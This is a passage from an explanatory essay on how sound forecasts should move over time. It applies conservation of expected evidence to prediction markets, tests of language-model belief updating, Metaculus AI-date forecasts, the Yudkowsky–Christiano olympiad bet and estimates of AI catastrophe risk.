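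In sport, timing matters more. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as the end approached. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studies Kalshi's basketball markets during play, when everyone can see the score, and concludes that prices may still adjust gradually if traders are inattentive or trading is costly. An analyst who pooled all of a market's prices could easily miss faults that appear only on one subject or in the last minutes.

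Researchers have also begun to test language models this way. The score that He and colleagues used is zero if a model's starting belief does not predict how that belief changes, on average, as the model reasons. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket was 0.037, so a belief that started 50 points higher would gain nearly two points more at each step. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

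Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, but the models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, were all weak forecasters. Even those with scores near zero did little better than someone who always says 50%. The tests also covered only how models reason from information they already have, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a week of fresh news.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* comes closer to that. Five newer models chose laboratory experiments in batches, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. These models overreacted to new data, most of all to the first results, and showed no sign of holding on to their initial beliefs.

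The same paper corrects a flaw in both tests. Researchers have to estimate a model's beliefs from its words or choices, and their estimates contain random error. If today's estimate is too high by chance, tomorrow's will probably be lower even if the model's belief hasn't changed. In simulations of a perfectly rational agent, this error alone produced a score of about −0.035 on He and colleagues' measure, nearly as large as the average they reported for forecasting but in the opposite direction. The correction brought the simulated score back to about zero, while the overreaction in the laboratory study remained. He and colleagues did not make this correction, so if their estimates contained the same kind of error, the models they tested were more stubborn than the published scores suggest.

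### Anticipating the consensus

If a crowd updates slowly, a quicker forecaster can reach the right answer before it does. Lewis warns that an overconfident forecaster will seem to be doing the same thing. Suppose the consensus correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while a rival with no extra knowledge gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and as the evidence comes in on those nine, the consensus rises towards 99%, so the rival appears to have been right early on nine questions out of ten.

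A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which people get the best expected score by stating their true credence, reverses this impression. With the error counted on both "yes" and "no", as in the tournament, the averages are:

Consensus: 2 × (9 × 0.10² + 1 × 0.90²)/10 = 0.180

Rival: 2 × (9 × 0.01² + 1 × 0.99²)/10 = 0.196

Dividing these scores by two gives 0.090 and 0.098, the same as for the sound 10% forecast and the forecast cut to 1% on the first day. Here too, the rival does worse because of one large loss.

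The loss may not show up for a while. There is a 73% chance that the first three events all happen and a 59% chance that the first five do, and until one fails to happen, the rival's record is better on any scoring rule. After nine successes in a row, the results are 2.4 times as likely if 99% was the right forecast as if 90% was. If the tenth event then fails to happen, the results are about four times as likely if 90% was right.

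## Reading forecasts of AI and other catastrophic risks

The reasoning in Lewis's post applies to many published forecasts of AI and of catastrophes, though the post makes no forecast about AI and mentions it only in the footnote quoting Yudkowsky. Some of these forecasts give a date. Others give the chance of a disaster before a deadline, or of one that can happen only if something else happens first.

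### Dates

Lewis extends the argument from probabilities to quantities, such as the number of years until an event. These estimates are usually lopsided too, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that some kind of AI is equally likely to arrive on any given day, with an average wait of ten years. After a year without it, the average wait is still ten years, so the expected date is a year later. There is a 37% chance that the AI doesn't arrive in the first ten years, so a sound forecaster could quite easily go on saying "ten years away" for a decade. The passage of time mechanically changes the forecast here, although Lewis had conceded to the sceptic that it has no such effect on questions that ask for a date.

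Conservation of expected evidence applies to the mean arrival date and to the chance that the AI arrives by a fixed year, such as 2040, but not to the median that forecasting sites usually show. The median is the date by which the AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The table shows the example over one year, starting in January 2026.

| | Now | After a year without the AI (90.5% likely) | If the AI arrives that year (9.5% likely) | Average of the two |
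|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean date, in years from now | 10.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Median date, in years from now | 6.9 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Chance by January 2040 | 75.3% | 72.7% | 100% | 75.3% |

If the AI arrives, the mean date moves 9.5 years earlier, just enough to offset, on average, the more likely slip of one year. The median moves only 6.4 years earlier, so on average it ends up about 0.3 years later than it started. A sound median can therefore drift even on average. The chance of arrival by a fixed year is a better check for bad drift in an AI forecast, because it shouldn't drift on average if the forecast is sound. The same is true of the mean date, but it isn't finite if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

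Lewis expects the expected value of a quantity to move gradually towards the most likely value most of the time, and occasionally to jump far into the tail. The expected value of a start-up, for example, usually falls towards zero but occasionally rises sharply. Waiting times need not follow this pattern. If the hazard is constant, the event is most likely to happen on the first day, yet each year without the event moves the expected date further from that day.

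Other kinds of news can bring the date closer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that current methods will produce the AI in 10 years and a 20% chance that it will need new methods and take 50. The mean wait is 18 years. If an experiment next month will settle which is true, the mean will probably fall to about 10 years, but it might jump to about 50. A sound forecast of when the AI will arrive can therefore drift in either direction, depending on what forecasters are about to learn.

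### The dispute over Metaculus's AI date

In the spring of 2022, the forecast dates on Metaculus moved closer twice. The first shift, of about five years, prompted Yudkowsky's remark of 18 April about people who update predictably. A similar shift followed in May, after DeepMind published Gato, a single system that could play games, caption images and hold a conversation.

On 20 May Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky was mocking the Metaculus forecasters without having a forecasting record himself. Such a record needs forecasts made in advance, with probabilities, clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made "a successful advance prediction". In April he had asked what the forecast would look like in three years, and he said this implied that the date would move earlier again. But he hadn't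 given a probability or stated a direction. Eli Tyre pointed out under Jotto999's post that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and most people would have forgotten about it.

A commenter called artifex thought the prediction would have been unimpressive even if Yudkowsky had made it clearly. The Metaculus date was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance of a five-year shortening at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance of a five-year lengthening. Both happened. The date was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later March 2038. Someone certain of a shortening would have given it only 1.25 times the probability artifex did. But artifex conceded that some of the site's changes were predictable even on average, and blamed this on how little time its unpaid forecasters had.

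Yudkowsky's defenders said he had already updated years earlier. Zack_M_Davis pointed to AlphaGo, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, said Gato only combined components that had already been published. David Johnston, who had forecast on the Metaculus question, gave a good reason to update on Gato anyway. The question required one system that could handle both language tests and a game, and Johnston had doubted anyone would bother to build one soon, even once it was possible. Gato removed that doubt, and Johnston's forecast moved from 2034 to 2026.

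So a forecaster could have known in 2021 roughly what AI could do and still have had good reason to change their forecast date in 2022. It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky had been nearer the truth, because he had declined to name years, partly because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He acknowledged only that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050.

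### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did put a number on one disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Under the terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because his probability was twice as high. Otherwise Christiano would earn an eighth of a bit, because the 92% he gave to that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

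Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI's model got the same score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, and traders on prediction markets had thought a gold that year unlikely.

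One bit of credit doubles the odds, so someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now give Yudkowsky at most 67%. Even that is justified only if the bet captured what they really disagreed about, and Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise. One commenter thought that observers should multiply the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2. Both men had also considered a gold improbable, and a commenter who gave it 30% beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

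A gold medal was also an imprecise measure of ability. Christiano had warned that some years' problems happen to suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

The bet also happens to contain a good example of sound drift. Christiano gave a 25% chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would exist by 2040, and said that an olympiad gold might raise this to 40%. With an 8% chance of a gold, conservation of expected evidence fixes what should happen otherwise:

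(25% − 8% × 40%) / 92% = 23.7%

Christiano therefore had a 92% chance of becoming slightly less confident in early AI and an 8% chance of becoming much more confident. The 8% outcome occurred, and Christiano had planned to become 15 points more confident if it did.

### Risks with a deadline

A commenter on Carlsmith's May 2023 essay supposed that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until 2050, and that if it hasn't done so by then it never will. With 27 years to go, the total risk is about 24%. After ten safe years it is 16%, and with ten years left it is just under 10%, although the risk in any one year is still 1%.

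The forecast fell from 24% to 10% only because less time was left, as it would for any constant hazard. A newspaper that compared the two figures might still report that the risk had more than halved.

To find out whether the danger itself has changed, a reader has to allow for the time remaining. If p is the chance of the event in the next n years and the hazard is steady, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

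Suppose a forecaster in 2030 gives a 20% chance of nuclear war by 2050, then in 2040 lowers it to 15%. The forecast has gone down, but the yearly risk it implies has gone up from 1.1% to 1.6%. A forecast for "the next 20 years", whose deadline moves a year later each year, would show the increase directly.

Safe years can also lower a forecaster's estimate of the hazard itself, but only slightly when the hazard is small. Ten safe years are only about 1.1 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to record the jump to 100%, so any record of extinction forecasts will contain only the small falls and will look like slow updating on tests that track a forecast's movements.

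### Risks that depend on an earlier step

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about people who become more worried about AI each time a better system comes out. If they expected the better system, why should seeing it make them more worried? Carlsmith suspects that they, and Carlsmith too, often believe in advance that AI will improve but don't feel it until it happens.

Some of this growing worry can be sound. In Katja Grace's waterfall example, the passengers' estimated risk of dying will probably rise from 8% to 10% as they find no sign marking the river as safe. Carlsmith thinks AI may be similar for someone who expects human-level AI by 2070 but gives it only a small chance of killing everyone. Each year that progress doesn't stall makes the dangerous period more likely, and evidence that humanity will get through it safely may come only later.

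But the rise has a limit. Let p be the present credence. The average of later credences is p, and it can't be smaller than the contribution from the cases in which the credence has grown at least x-fold:

p ≥ (x × p) × P(credence grows at least x-fold)

Dividing by x × p shows that the probability of an x-fold rise is at most 1/x. The same limit applies to the chance of ever reaching that level. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one-in-10,000 chance of it ever rising above 0.2%. Thorstad later called even one in five million too generous, and he doubts that such estimates make sense at all. The limit also applies to pessimists,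 so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never drop to 99%.

Carlsmith applied this to an estimate from 2021, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070. It also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so the risk if such AI did exist was

5% / 65% = 7.7%

Soon afterwards Carlsmith more than doubled the 5% estimate. Certainty that the AI was coming would have justified raising it only to 7.7%, so the waterfall pattern can't explain the rest of the increase. Carlsmith might have received surprising evidence about the danger, but thought it more likely that the first number was wrong. That seems a fair reading, especially since Carlsmith had realised on reflection that seeing such machines would be much more frightening than an 8% risk implies.

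Carlsmith also recalls hearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept observations as a reason to worry more about AI, but only theoretical arguments as a reason to worry less. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out. If seeing a deceptive AI would raise the forecast, then looking where one would probably show up and not finding it must lower the forecast at least a little.

None of this is a reason to stick to an old number. Carlsmith warns that someone who once said one in five million and now thinks 20% shouldn't lower the new estimate to look consistent. The limit shows that either something was wrong or something very surprising happened, but not which.

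### How often an estimate should move

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* estimates how often a forecast of AI catastrophe should move. A forecast that moves up or down one point at a time takes about 2,500 moves, on average, to get from 50% to certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five moves a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because some news is much bigger than the rest, but still thought an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

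Lawrence objected that the answer depends almost entirely on the size of the steps. With ten-point moves, 25 would be enough. If the catastrophe gives no warning, nearly every weekly change will be tiny. The two eventually agreed that both kinds of model are possible, although the one in which only the catastrophe itself is informative hardly ever fits a well-informed forecaster. They also advised people not to aim for one-point changes, and to think about the question rather than their own updating.

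This seems the right conclusion, because conservation of expected evidence fixes the expected total of the squared changes in a credence. A credence of 10% can move by one point 900 times on average before the question is settled, but by five points only 36 times. Someone who starts at 10% and moves five points every week will reach that average in about eight months. One reader of Kwa's post, whose estimate often moved by five points within three weeks, calculated that this was too much. Someone replied that this was true to some degree, but that a lot of the information about AI would arrive gradually. For example, a company releases a model, and researchers spend the next few months finding out what it can do.

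Repeated swings in a forecast are harder to justify than drift in one direction. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a sound forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Someone who feels hopeful about AI one day and hopeless a few days later is probably remembering different arguments each time.

### AI dates in 2025 and 2026

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus users in mid-2023 expected "weakly general" AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. It had not arrived by the end of that month, and by around the middle of 2026 the Metaculus median was September 2027. The range shown around the median was lopsided in the way Lewis describes, extending 11 months earlier but 26 months later.

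The date had therefore slipped by about 20 months in three years. Under a constant hazard it would have slipped by the full three years. The smaller slip may mean that AI had advanced faster than forecasters expected, but it could also have happened without any news if they thought that the AI became more likely each year. The missed date does not discredit the 2023 forecast, which had given January 2026 only about even odds. As Johnston's reasoning shows, a question with such particular requirements can also stay open for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

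Individual forecasters changed direction too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charted how well-known AI researchers' predictions of when AI would automate most cognitive work changed from about 2023 to April 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that most people moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 nearly everyone who changed moved them further away, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These reversals are evidence against the idea that AI forecasters only ever move towards shorter dates. They don't show that the changes were the right size, and the chart's author had to guess some of the ranges.

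The reasons forecasters give for an update are more useful than its direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) found that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed 24 months away would take between 27 and 34 months, which is a good reason for a later date. But the update also changed the forecasting model, so part of any change in its dates may come from the new method rather than from new facts about AI.

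Agreement among forecasters can also mislead. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all of the expert groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. The groups were all watching the same AI systems, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached its view separately. Groups that define the AI in question differently are also hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reduces this problem by repeating a question that its panel of experts and skilled forecasters first answered in the summer of 2025.

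A large revision by one person needs the same care. Suppose a commentator gave a 20% chance that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030 and, after a run of AI advances in mathematics, now gives 60%. The passage of time can't explain the rise, since each month without such AI lowers the chance that it will arrive by 2030. By the commentator's own earlier forecast, such a rise had at most a one-in-three chance of happening. Whether it is justified depends on how likely the commentator had thought those advances were, and on how strongly they suggest that AI will be able to do the rest of what experts do.
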